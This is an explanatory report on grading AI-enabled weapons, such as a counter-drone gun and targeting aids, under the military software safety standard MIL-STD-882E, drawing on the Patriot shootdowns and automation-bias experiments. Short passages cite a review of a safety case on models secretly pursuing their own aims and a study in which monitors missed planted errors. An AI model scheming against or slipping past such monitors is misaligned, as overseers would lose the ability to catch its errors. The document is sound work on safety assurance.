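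Developers can adapt the task table if the buyer approves. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities recommend changing which indices require a task, but not the wording of the tasks. They acknowledge that money and time may influence these choices, but warn that this will probably increase risk, or at least cause trouble with the review boards.

If the index 1 tasks are unspecified or unfinished, the standard requires engineers to record the software's contribution to the system's risk as High. The programme manager must then document a decision either to pay for the tasks or to prepare a formal assessment so that an official with the necessary authority can accept a High risk. The users' representative must also agree in writing before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

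The recorded risk can be High even if nobody has found a fault in the software. In the standard's ordinary risk matrix, a catastrophic mishap is a High risk only if engineers expect it to happen at least "sometime in the life of an item". Skipping the index 1 tasks therefore gives the software the same rating as a hazard that will probably kill someone during the weapon's service. Skipping the index 2 tasks gives a Serious risk, the rating for a catastrophic mishap that is unlikely but possible.

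This puts the burden of proof on the programme but doesn't stop it from fielding the weapon, because an official may still sign off, and in wartime may have good reasons to. The rule is also better at catching missing work than poor work. A hurried code review counts as complete unless a reviewer checks what it examined and rejects it.

The risk from a known hazard must be accepted before people are exposed to it, including during tests. The gun's developers would need a signature accepting the risk before a crewed helicopter could fly past the live gun on a test range. Under the guide, a change to safety-relevant software is complete only when engineers have analysed and tested the modified function to its assigned level. A retrained network is a modified function, so developers who retrain the gun's network every month would have to do the index 1 tasks every month.

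### Grading the gun

| Mode | What can prevent a wrong shot | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: the gun fires alone | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| B: the gun fires unless stopped | The operator, given enough time | 2 | 1 |
| A: the operator fires, relying on the network's display | The operator, with no independent information | 2 | 1 |
| A: the operator fires, with independent safeguards for each hazard | The operator and the safeguards | 3 | 2 |

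Modes B and C have the same index, so giving the operator a veto does not reduce the developers' work. This is sensible, because a veto that the operator has seconds to use is weak protection against a death. The two modes would differ only if the worst credible result were critical, in which case mode C would stay at index 1 and mode B would drop to index 2.

In mode A, the operator has to complete the command to fire, which is half of the definition of category 3. The other half is redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. An operator who sees only a box on a screen marked "hostile" has no independent way to know that the label is wrong. The guide's advice on fault trees, to set the software's probability of failure to one, is a useful check. Here, that means assuming that the network has labelled a helicopter hostile and looking for anything else that would prevent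 the shot. A camera picture clear enough for the operator to recognise the helicopter would help. The friendly-aircraft block would also help, unless the helicopter's transponder is broken.

The same check is needed for a missed drone, where the block does not help. The gun would need some other protection, such as a display that shows unlabelled tracks and lets the operator fire at them, or a second weapon with its own sensors. If there are safeguards against only one of the two hazards, the labelling function stays in category 2 and at index 1.

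Moving from index 1 to index 2 brings a modest benefit, since it removes only the code analysis. The safeguard also adds work, because the Department counts anything that mitigates a potentially catastrophic hazard as a safety-critical item. The program that holds the gun in mode A stays at index 1, because if it fails, the gun may fire before the operator knows that anything has changed.

A commander cannot get the less strict index by promising to use only mode A, because engineers have to assess each hazard across all of a system's modes. If the gun on the base can switch to mode C, its labelling function needs index 1 even if the switch has never left A. A maker who wants the less strict index would have to remove modes B and C from the product.

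### What the severity scale leaves out

The military severity scale puts one death and a thousand deaths in the same category, "catastrophic". A gun that could bring down a helicopter with a crew of four gets the same severity as a long-range missile battery that could bring down an airliner with 300 people on board. So does an accident that destroys an empty aircraft worth $10 million. The FAA separates one or a few deaths from the loss of a whole airliner. Adding a higher category to the military scale would not change the index unless it came with extra tasks, because index 1 already requires every task on the list. But the people who accept the remaining risk need to know how many people might die, so a risk assessment for the missile battery should give that number as well as the category. With formal approval, a service can also adopt its own version of the tables, which could add a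 category for mass casualties along with further tests.

A mishap must be "unintentional", which is hard to apply to weapons because people fire them on purpose. Suppose that in mode A the operator approves a shot at a target displayed as a drone, and the gun destroys the friendly helicopter exactly as commanded. On one reading, this is a mishap because nobody intended to kill the crew, so its causes belong in the hazard analysis. On another, the gun worked and the operator made a targeting error, so safety engineers have nothing to fix. According to a briefing for NDIA, an American defence industry association, the 2012 edition added "unplanned" to the definition of a hazard to emphasise that mishaps are typically not planned events. That does not settle the matter, because the operator planned the shot but not the deaths.

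The first reading is better because the alternative would exclude the most important failure of a target recognition system from its safety analysis. The alternative would also fit badly with Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. DeLuca and Vega describe the directive as calling for safety certification standards that reduce the risk of unintended engagements.

Deaths from a drone that the network missed are harder to count as mishaps. The definition of category 2 gives some support for counting them, because it covers software whose failure will "allow, or fail to prevent," a mishap. But a contractor could object that an enemy attack is not a mishap. The programme should therefore settle the question at the start, in the list of agreed terms that the 2018 guide calls for, and get any departure from the standard's definitions approved. Otherwise, two competent engineers could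 draw up different hazard lists for the same gun.

A commander may lawfully order a strike on a military target while expecting it to kill civilians nearby. Those deaths are civilian harm under Change 1, but they are not unintentional in the ordinary sense, so they may not count as mishaps, which are the events that the severity scale grades.

The severity scale does not account for escalation. If the gun shot down a neighbouring country's $500,000 surveillance drone that had strayed over the fence, and nobody was hurt, the severity would be marginal. For this hazard alone, the labelling function would be index 3 in modes B and C, and index 4 in mode A with full safeguards. Yet the neighbour might retaliate, and the result could be far worse than a lost helicopter. An analyst could try to count the deaths in a resulting war, but the guide defines severity by the "most reasonable credible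 mishap", and few engineers would be willing to say that a war fits that definition.

The omission matters little for the gun, since the helicopter hazard puts the labelling function at index 1 anyway. It matters more for software that harms nobody directly. A program that summarises intelligence for a headquarters might describe an enemy exercise as preparation for an attack. Because no hardware is involved and a person makes every decision, its developers could place it in category 4 with a low severity, and would then have to do only some safety-specific testing. For systems like this, somebody outside the safety process has to judge how serious a mistake could be.

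### Arguing the category down

Because severity is nearly fixed for weapons, a programme that wants less work has a strong incentive to focus on the control category. For a catastrophic hazard, moving from category 2 to 3 removes the code analysis and lowers the risk assigned to unfinished work from High to Serious. Moving to category 4 also removes the design analysis and lowers that risk to Medium, which needs no formal agreement from the users' representative.

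The standard uses "control entity" for whoever or whatever can step in, which may be a person or another program. A developer can therefore count a software check as the entity that completes a command, and claim category 3 for a function that no human oversees. That may be legitimate if the check is independent, but not if both programs read the same camera or use the same track, because one bad input would then defeat both.

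Category 4 is for information of a "safety-related" nature, a term the standard uses elsewhere for a severity of marginal or negligible. Information that could lead to a death is "safety-critical", which is the term in category 3, where the system needs several independent safeguards. Taken strictly, then, a function that could kill somebody should never be in category 4, even if it is a targeting aid whose developers say that it only informs the human who makes the decision. The matrix nevertheless has a box for a catastrophic function in category 4, with an index of 3, so the text does not settle the question. A reviewer who finds a targeting aid in that box should ask why it is not in category 3 and, if it lacks the safeguards for category 3, why it is not in category 2.

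Arguments about the category can be honest, and some are right. A good safeguard reduces the danger, and a scheme that gave no credit for it would discourage designers from adding one. The programme should justify that credit with evidence. For each hazard, it should name whoever or whatever steps in, show what information they have that the software did not supply, and state how much time they need and how much they will have. If the safeguard is a person, the evidence should include how often people in that position catch the error in trials. Training and written procedures are not enough on their own. The Department ranks them last among ways to reduce risk and advises against relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards.

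### The long revision

People inside the Department have known for years that the standard fits AI poorly. In January 2021, the Air Force's materiel command drafted a revision F with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking" (Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). According to the letter, software safety analysis had always assumed deterministic software, which behaves the same way every time it gets the same input. The draft was to include a separate AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, but both were unfinished.

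In September 2021 the Department chartered a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, replace it with a civilian one or cancel it. American law favours civilian standards where they are practical, so the group first looked for a civilian replacement. Hales reports that it identified 31 candidates and found only one viable enough to evaluate in full, SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard.

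The group then examined MIL-STD-882E itself. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), the group had found 62 gaps by October 2024 and scheduled six meetings to discuss them. The choice between revising and replacing the standard was still open. If the Department's standardisation council approved a revision, the Air Force would publish revision F and then plan a revision G.

No revision F seems to have appeared since. In June 2026 a standards catalogue still listed Change 1 of the Air Force standard as the latest edition, and a safety supplement that the Air Force (2026) issued in May also refers to MIL-STD-882E. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* names AI as a challenge for the discipline and lists the working group as still updating the standard.

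In the meantime, programmes can use guidelines, described by Green, that the Navy engineer Bruce Nagy wrote in 2022 for the Navy's weapons safety office. They contain 14 tasks for AI functions, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. Each task consists of questions about the function's safety and reliability, and developers do more tasks when they need more confidence in the function. The tasks are binding only if a programme adopts them, so a buyer who wants them for the gun's network has to add them to the task table and get the developer's agreement.

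## Deciding how much credit to give a human operator

In the gun's mode A, an operator decides whether to fire on the network's recommendation. If the operator and other independent safeguards would catch the network's mistakes, the labelling function moves from control category 2 to 3 and from index 1 to 2. To earn that credit, the programme has to show that the operator, with the display and time available, would notice a wrong label and hold fire. Crews of the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, failed to do so twice in 2003, early in the Iraq war.

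### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. These correspond to the gun's modes A and B. The Army psychologist John Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where wrong identifications are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

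Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not respond to an electronic identification query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The crew saw a missile symbol and had almost no information that could contradict it. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably a power supply failure that the cockpit did not show.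 Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The identification check was not fully independent of the missile label, because the software treated a missing reply as one sign of a missile. The same fault therefore helped to produce the wrong label and then seemed to confirm it.

Commanders responded by leaving batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before any shot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley writes that an officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires. The interceptor's seeker detected no ballistic missile but did detect a Navy F/A-18, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

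The official summary differs on this point. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Washington Post, 2004) reports that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch. On either account, involving more people did not help, because they were all judging tracks on a screen.

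The inquiries also weighed the causes differently. Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile covered types from all over the world, but the crew needed criteria for the types Iraq had. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

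The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened its defended areas, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same month. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, crews would have seen about nine false missiles, as many as the real ones. The crews' trust in the system was reasonable when the target was a real missile, but it endangered friendly aircraft.

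A programme grading Patriot at the time could have claimed category 3 by pointing to the operator, the identification check and the launchers on standby. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", which is category 1 in the grading scheme.

### What the operator needs

Operators need enough time to check more than the label, and assessors should measure that time in the middle of an ordinary quiet shift. An Army general described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are very poor at staying alert when nothing happens for hours, so a rested volunteer who expects a target will respond faster than a real operator.

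Time to decide is of little use to an operator without independent information. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a reporter named Riggs recalled false missile tracks on Patriot screens. In one command post, the operators were staring at their displays when a technician from the manufacturer ran into the room and shouted at them not to shoot.

The operator also needs the authority to refuse, which can conflict with the need for time. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' right to fire even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the change effectively took Patriot out of the campaign.

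Training has to include cases in which the system is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, only recently according to FlightGlobal, but the training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The Army later taught crews to question the system's labels, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened the training and that soldiers still left the job before they were truly proficient. He also wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when a test departed from the script.

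Workload affects all of these, because an operator who can check one track properly may not be able to check three. Hawley accepts that heavy automation is right against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm human operators. A programme designing for such an attack should do the index 1 work and not claim credit for an operator who cannot help.

Most of these conditions depend on the design. The policy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so an assessor should examine the operator's role before anyone builds the display.

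### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

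Each person judged ten times, within 7 or 10 seconds, whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most of the time they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. About half of the advice was wrong. On the easier pictures, where a careful look could settle the matter, cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and civilians in 18.2 per cent. (The headline rates, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they also count the trials in which the advice was right.)

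The cadets therefore resisted about 11 of every 12 wrong recommendations, which is a real safeguard. But they gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and they met wrong advice often enough to stay suspicious. The gun's operator may lack both conditions. A good network is seldom wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). Telling the gun's operators that its network had passed the index 1 tests might therefore make them less likely to challenge it.

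Both groups kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their aversion to AI advice, because the count seems to include people who had already answered correctly. The experiment also could not show whether people notice a danger that the system fails to mention, as an operator would have to do if the system missed a drone.

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found more scepticism among serving personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Bruce Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid, especially if many civilians might die. More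 detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. For grading, the main limitation is that reluctance to approve doesn't show skill at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Operators who rejected a third of all targets at random would look cautious but catch only about a third of the errors.

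In the Australian study *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), people decided whether to shoot in simulated battles, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference in simple situations where people trusted their own eyes. This is somewhat reassuring for the gun on a clear day, but less so when the target is 800 metres away and looks like a dot.

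The choice of participants seems to explain some of the disagreement between studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that the studies that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Several that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a result from the general public, whether or not it shows bias, and ask for trials with the people who will operate the weapon.

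Operators can also reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) treats operators' distrust of an AI aid as a hazard in missile defence. Trials of the gun should count the drones that operators wrongly let through as well as the helicopters they save.

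### Decision aids that recommend targets

A decision aid does not fire weapons, so its developers can easily argue that a person makes every decision. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons does not cover aids that recommend targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The assurance level may therefore be one of the few formal checks on such software.

The argument for credit often fails because of workload. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. If checking one target against other sources takes an analyst two hours, 50 a day would need about 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts, but armed forces usually buy these systems to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with 20 people using the Maven targeting system, performed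 comparably to a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff. Some of the 2003 staff presumably caught mistakes, and a programme that claims credit for human review should say who catches them now.

The approval step may not be the most important human decision. Early press reports said Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, an AI system that searches for suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. An assessor should ask who sets that confidence threshold, because it determines how many wrong names reach the people who check them.

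One way to reduce reviewers' workload is to show them only the serious cases. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapted the severity categories of MIL-STD-882E to sort faults found in an AI system that audits financial documents. Its rules sent 243 findings to human reviewers and 10,210 to automatic tracking. Yet the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, so those errors could have passed without human review. If a targeting aid used such a filter, the filter would determine which errors a person could catch, so it would need an assurance level as demanding as the aid's own.

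### One language model, several levels

Because a level belongs to a function in use, one general-purpose language model can need several.

| Use of the same model | Who could catch an error | Control category | Severity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a memo about office parking | Nobody needs to | 5 | Negligible | 5 |
| Summarises news for staff, who use it only as background | Any reader, at leisure | 4 | Marginal | 4 |
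| Ranks targets, and analysts check each one against independent sources, with a second safeguard behind them | The analysts and the second safeguard | 3 | Catastrophic | 2 |
| Ranks targets, and officers must act at once on the ranking | The officers, with little time | 2 | Catastrophic | 1 |

A headquarters can move down this table without anyone deciding to. Suppose an officer asks the news summariser which enemy sites seem most active. The answer is useful, so the officer pastes it into the notes for a targeting meeting. A month later the meeting starts from the model's list, and soon nobody has time to read the reports behind it. The software has not changed, so the rule that engineers must retest modified software may not prompt anyone to act. The file still shows index 4, but the function now needs index 1. Nobody has done the index 1 tasks, so under the standard its contribution to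 risk would be recorded as High, and no official has accepted that risk.

To prevent this, the grader has to describe the use as carefully as the software. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how easily developers omit that description. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They could not tell whether the argument covered only the model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They therefore estimated the criticality themselves from severity, exposure and controllability, and judged it probably high.

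The record for a military model should list the data the model can reach, the tools it can operate, the people who may use it and the decisions they may base on its answers. If any of these change, the model should be graded again. Written rules alone will probably fail on a service with more than a million users, so the memo-drafting version should have no connection to target data or strike-planning software. Supervisors should also read a sample of real requests, since users may type in target data themselves.

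### A test for the assessor

An assessor can decide whether to allow credit by asking six questions about each hazard. Suppose that the gun's maker offers a version with only mode A, a daylight and thermal camera, and one operator. The answers might be:

| Question | Helicopter labelled hostile | Drone that the network misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is there time to check? | Yes. The operator needs 9 seconds, and a drone would cross the gun's range in 16 | Not shown, because nothing prompts the operator to start |
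| Does the operator have information that the software did not supply? | By day, a clear picture. At night, a warm dot | Only if the camera happens to point the right way |
| Can the operator overrule the software without asking anyone? | Yes, by not firing | No. The gun accepts only targets that the network has labelled hostile |
| Has the operator practised on this error? | Yes, but always with a warning beforehand | No |
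| Do these answers hold at the busiest credible moment? | No. Two targets at once need 18 seconds | No |
| How often did operators catch the error in unannounced trials? | Nobody has run them | Nobody has run them |

A single "no" or missing answer is enough to refuse credit for that hazard under those conditions. The operator gets no credit here, so the labelling function stays in category 2 and at index 1.

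In mode A, an operator who runs out of time and does nothing does not harm the helicopter. The danger is that an operator will fire because waiting feels riskier, as the Patriot crews' training encouraged them to do. The maker should therefore find out what operators do when they are unsure, as well as how quickly they act when they are sure.

The maker could fix most of these failures. It could let operators select unlabelled tracks, and add a simple alarm, separate from the network, to warn of anything flying fast towards the base. A feed from the control tower would help to identify helicopters at night. A second operator could share the load, or the conditions of use could limit each operator to one target at a time. The maker would then have to run trials with wrong labels hidden in ordinary shifts. Good results would not be enough for category 3, which also requires other independent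 safeguards for each hazard.

This work would save the maker only the code analysis, so accepting index 1 may be cheaper. The trials are still worth running, because the helicopter crews will depend on the operator whatever the index.

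## Gathering evidence for a neural network at each level

Index 1 requires an analysis of the code, which reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The gun's labelling network consists of a fairly short program, which mostly multiplies and adds, and millions of learned numbers. The program contains so few decisions that running it on a handful of images would execute every line and probably satisfy the coverage measures for airliner software. Replacing the learned numbers with random ones would make the labels worthless but leave the code and its coverage unchanged.

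In work for the US Navy, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) judged in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that developers probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function whose failure could be catastrophic. Testing every possible input instead would take too long, even for small systems. Under the rule on unfinished tasks, the network's contribution to risk would count as High, however well it performed in trials.

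The Navy engineers found nothing wrong with the grading, since a function gets the same severity, control category and index whether or not it has learned from data. The difficulty is in carrying out the tasks. One question on their list was what it means to analyse the design or code of a network that even its developer only partly understands.

### Redesigning to avoid index 1

The Navy engineers propose changing the design until the network no longer needs index 1. The developers first ask whether the function needs machine learning. If they already know every possible input and the right answer to each, ordinary code is enough. A function counts as AI if they have to build it from approximations, such as simulated images, or from a sample of the cases it will handle.

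Next they look for a person or a conventional program that can check the network. With redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard, a catastrophic function moves to control category 3 and index 2, which requires no code analysis. The Navy engineers treat category 3 as the best that such a function can achieve, so they would presumably not accept a targeting aid in category 4. If no check is possible, the developers have to document how often the network is likely to be wrong, where its training data came from and whether an outsider will review it. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, would write these duties into the contract and make the supplier explain why the function needs its degree of autonomy, so the gun's maker would have to justify mode C in writing.

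The Navy team developed the method on an invented system in which two walking robots carry hazardous packages to one person. Satellite navigation guides each robot most of the way, and an image-recognition network takes over near the recipient, as a seeker does in a guided missile. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. By 2021 the team had finished the design analysis but was still building the software, so the exercise shows how to organise the questions but not whether the remedy works.

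The remedy is good engineering where a real check exists. But it solves only part of the problem, because index 2 still requires an analysis of the design, and most of a network's design lies in its learned parameters. It also gives a programme that cannot complete the index 1 tasks another reason to claim credit for a safeguard that would not work.

### What aviation puts in place of code analysis

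The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its substitute learning assurance. It is meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model will also work on inputs that were not in its training data. Developers define the conditions of use, derive requirements for the data, and check that the data are complete and representative. They train the model and verify it on separate data. Then they convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again, because small computers often store the learned numbers less precisely. A track that scored just below the gun's firing threshold in the laboratory could score just above it in the field.

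Developers trace a neural network's requirements through its data. The gun must never treat a friendly helicopter as hostile, so the developers might require images of every helicopter type that uses the base, from all sides and at all distances within range. A reviewer can follow the links from that requirement to the images, to the version of the network trained on them, and to the test results. In ordinary code, a reviewer can also find the lines that implement a requirement and any that serve none, but nobody can do this with a network's learned numbers. EASA acknowledged in a paper for a 2026 meeting of the UN's aviation organisation that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

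Coverage is similarly measured over conditions of use instead of lines of code. Suppose the gun's developers distinguish three kinds of light, three kinds of weather, three distances, three viewing angles and two backgrounds, which makes 162 combinations. A collection of 5,000 helicopter images would average about 31 for each, but most would probably show the side of a helicopter on a clear day, and some combinations would have no images at all. A table of the counts shows the reviewer which combinations the network had no images to learn from, but it leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list, such as a helicopter carrying a load on a cable.

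EASA also sorts AI into levels, which are easy to confuse with assurance levels. They describe how the human and the machine share the work, so severity still has to be judged separately. Level 1 is assistance to a human, Level 2 is cooperation between the two, and Level 3 is advanced automation, where the human may be far away or absent. The gun's modes A, B and C correspond roughly to Levels 1, 2 and 3. EASA's numbers rise with autonomy, whereas in the American control categories 1 is the most autonomous.

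Most of this is not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for each branch of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes an EASA statement that describes "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and barring safety-related ones from learning while in service.

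The European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International have been writing a joint standard for the aviation industry, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. As in DO-178C, developers must meet objectives that become more demanding with the level, but the committee judges safety largely by measured performance and acceptable error.

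The standard's first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before use and then stay fixed. It leaves out security and human factors, which are both important for a weapon, and developers cannot use it for components above level C. Level C does not cover failures that can kill, so the standard would not apply to a network whose failure alone could bring down a helicopter.

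The network might still qualify as the level C component in a pair with an independent level A component, because the draft's limit applies to each component separately. If the final text keeps that wording, aviation's approach will be nearly the same as the Navy engineers' approach of letting the network do the difficult work and requiring the strictest evidence for a simpler component beside it.

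Engineers outside aviation can use ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, the field that IEC 61508 covers. It sorts AI into three classes by how well existing methods can handle it. In class I, existing safety standards are enough. In class II, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gaps. In class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. A separate scale records how the AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no possible effect on one. In place of tracing and code coverage, engineers list the properties the AI needs, such as robustness, and choose methods that give evidence for each. The gun's network would probably be in class II for a well-defined set of targets and in class III if its makers could not say what it would face. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives guidance, not requirements. Its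 successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements, but it was still in draft in 2025, so a buyer should check which parts are in force before citing it in a contract.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, also managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of complying with learning assurance. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, funded the project. An American review, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

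### What military testers can ask for

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook offers advice to government test teams and leaves a fuller treatment of safety engineering to later editions. A programme therefore has to decide for itself which of the methods it needs at its criticality index.

Testers begin with the data. They verify the data by checking that the labels are correct, the files are usable and nobody has tampered with them. They validate the data by asking whether they suit the mission. Ten thousand correctly labelled photographs of helicopters over desert would pass verification but fail validation for use at a base surrounded by forest. Department rules require both checks, followed by formal approval of the data for a specific use, but in early 2025 the Department had not yet issued instructions for doing this for machine learning.

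Two short documents replace some of the records that a code reviewer would use. A data card records where the data came from, why they were collected, how the developers altered them and what their known weaknesses are. A model card describes the network, its intended uses and its known faults. A buyer has to secure access to the underlying data in the contract, because a supplier may regard them as a trade secret.

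Developers typically keep back 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing. They should give part of that to outside testers and never use it themselves. If frames from one helicopter flight are in both the training and the test data, the network is tested on nearly the same pictures it was trained on, and its score will be too high. Each flight should therefore go entirely into one set or the other. Simulated images need a further check, because the network may learn a peculiarity of the simulator. The Department suggests comparing the statistical patterns of real and simulated data, and checking whether the network performs differently on each.

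Testers should also find out what the training rewarded. The Department gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose maker is paid for catching attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the device raises constant false alarms. A gun maker paid a bonus for each drone detected would have a similar reason to accept more helicopters mislabelled as drones.

Robustness tests measure the network's worst behaviour as well as its average. Ordinary test plans spread trials across the range of conditions, on the assumption that results change smoothly between them, but a network can fail in small regions between two trials that both succeeded. The Department therefore recommends using each result to choose the next trial, so that testers move towards the failures.

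Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right answer for every image. Testers change an input in a way that should change the output predictably or not at all. If they darken a picture of a helicopter slightly, shift it a few pixels or change the colour of the helicopter's paint, the label should stay the same. Each image yields many tests, and a single changed label is a finding. Other tools estimate which parts of an image influenced the label most. If every helicopter in the training data stood on a runway, these tools might reveal that the network has learned to recognise tarmac rather than helicopters.

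Engineers can sometimes go further and prove a limit mathematically, for instance that no change in brightness below a certain size will alter the label of a given image. The Department cites a tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons. Larger networks are much harder to verify, and many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas the computer in a weapon rounds its numbers. A proof about one image also does not apply to a very different one. Such proofs are worth the effort for a small network at index 1, but for large models that read text or complicated scenes, they are still mostly at the research stage.

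### Run-time monitors and the X-62A

A run-time monitor watches the network in use and intervenes when the network's output looks unsafe. The Department describes an arrangement in which a capable but unpredictable network runs in parallel with a simpler, more dependable component, and a third component chooses which one's output to use. The third component may check whether the present situation was rare in training, whether the input lies outside the range of the training data, or whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output.

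This moves part of the burden of proof from the network to ordinary software, which engineers know how to analyse, but it also creates more to test. Testers have to show that the monitor recognises the network's failures in time, that the switch works quickly in both directions, and that the simpler component can do the job when it takes over. If a person takes over instead, testers also have to examine that person's attention, fatigue and response time.

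The best-known flying example is the X-62A, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. In December 2022 AI programs flew it for more than 17 hours in a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 they flew it in close dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft passed nose to nose about 600 metres apart.

The AI, which had learned to fight in simulation, chose the manoeuvres, but the aircraft kept its normal F-16 flight controls. Automatic limits could disconnect the experimental system, and safety pilots on board could switch the AI off. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. Across 21 flights the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, a pace that would be hard to justify if it had to prove each new version safe without these safeguards.

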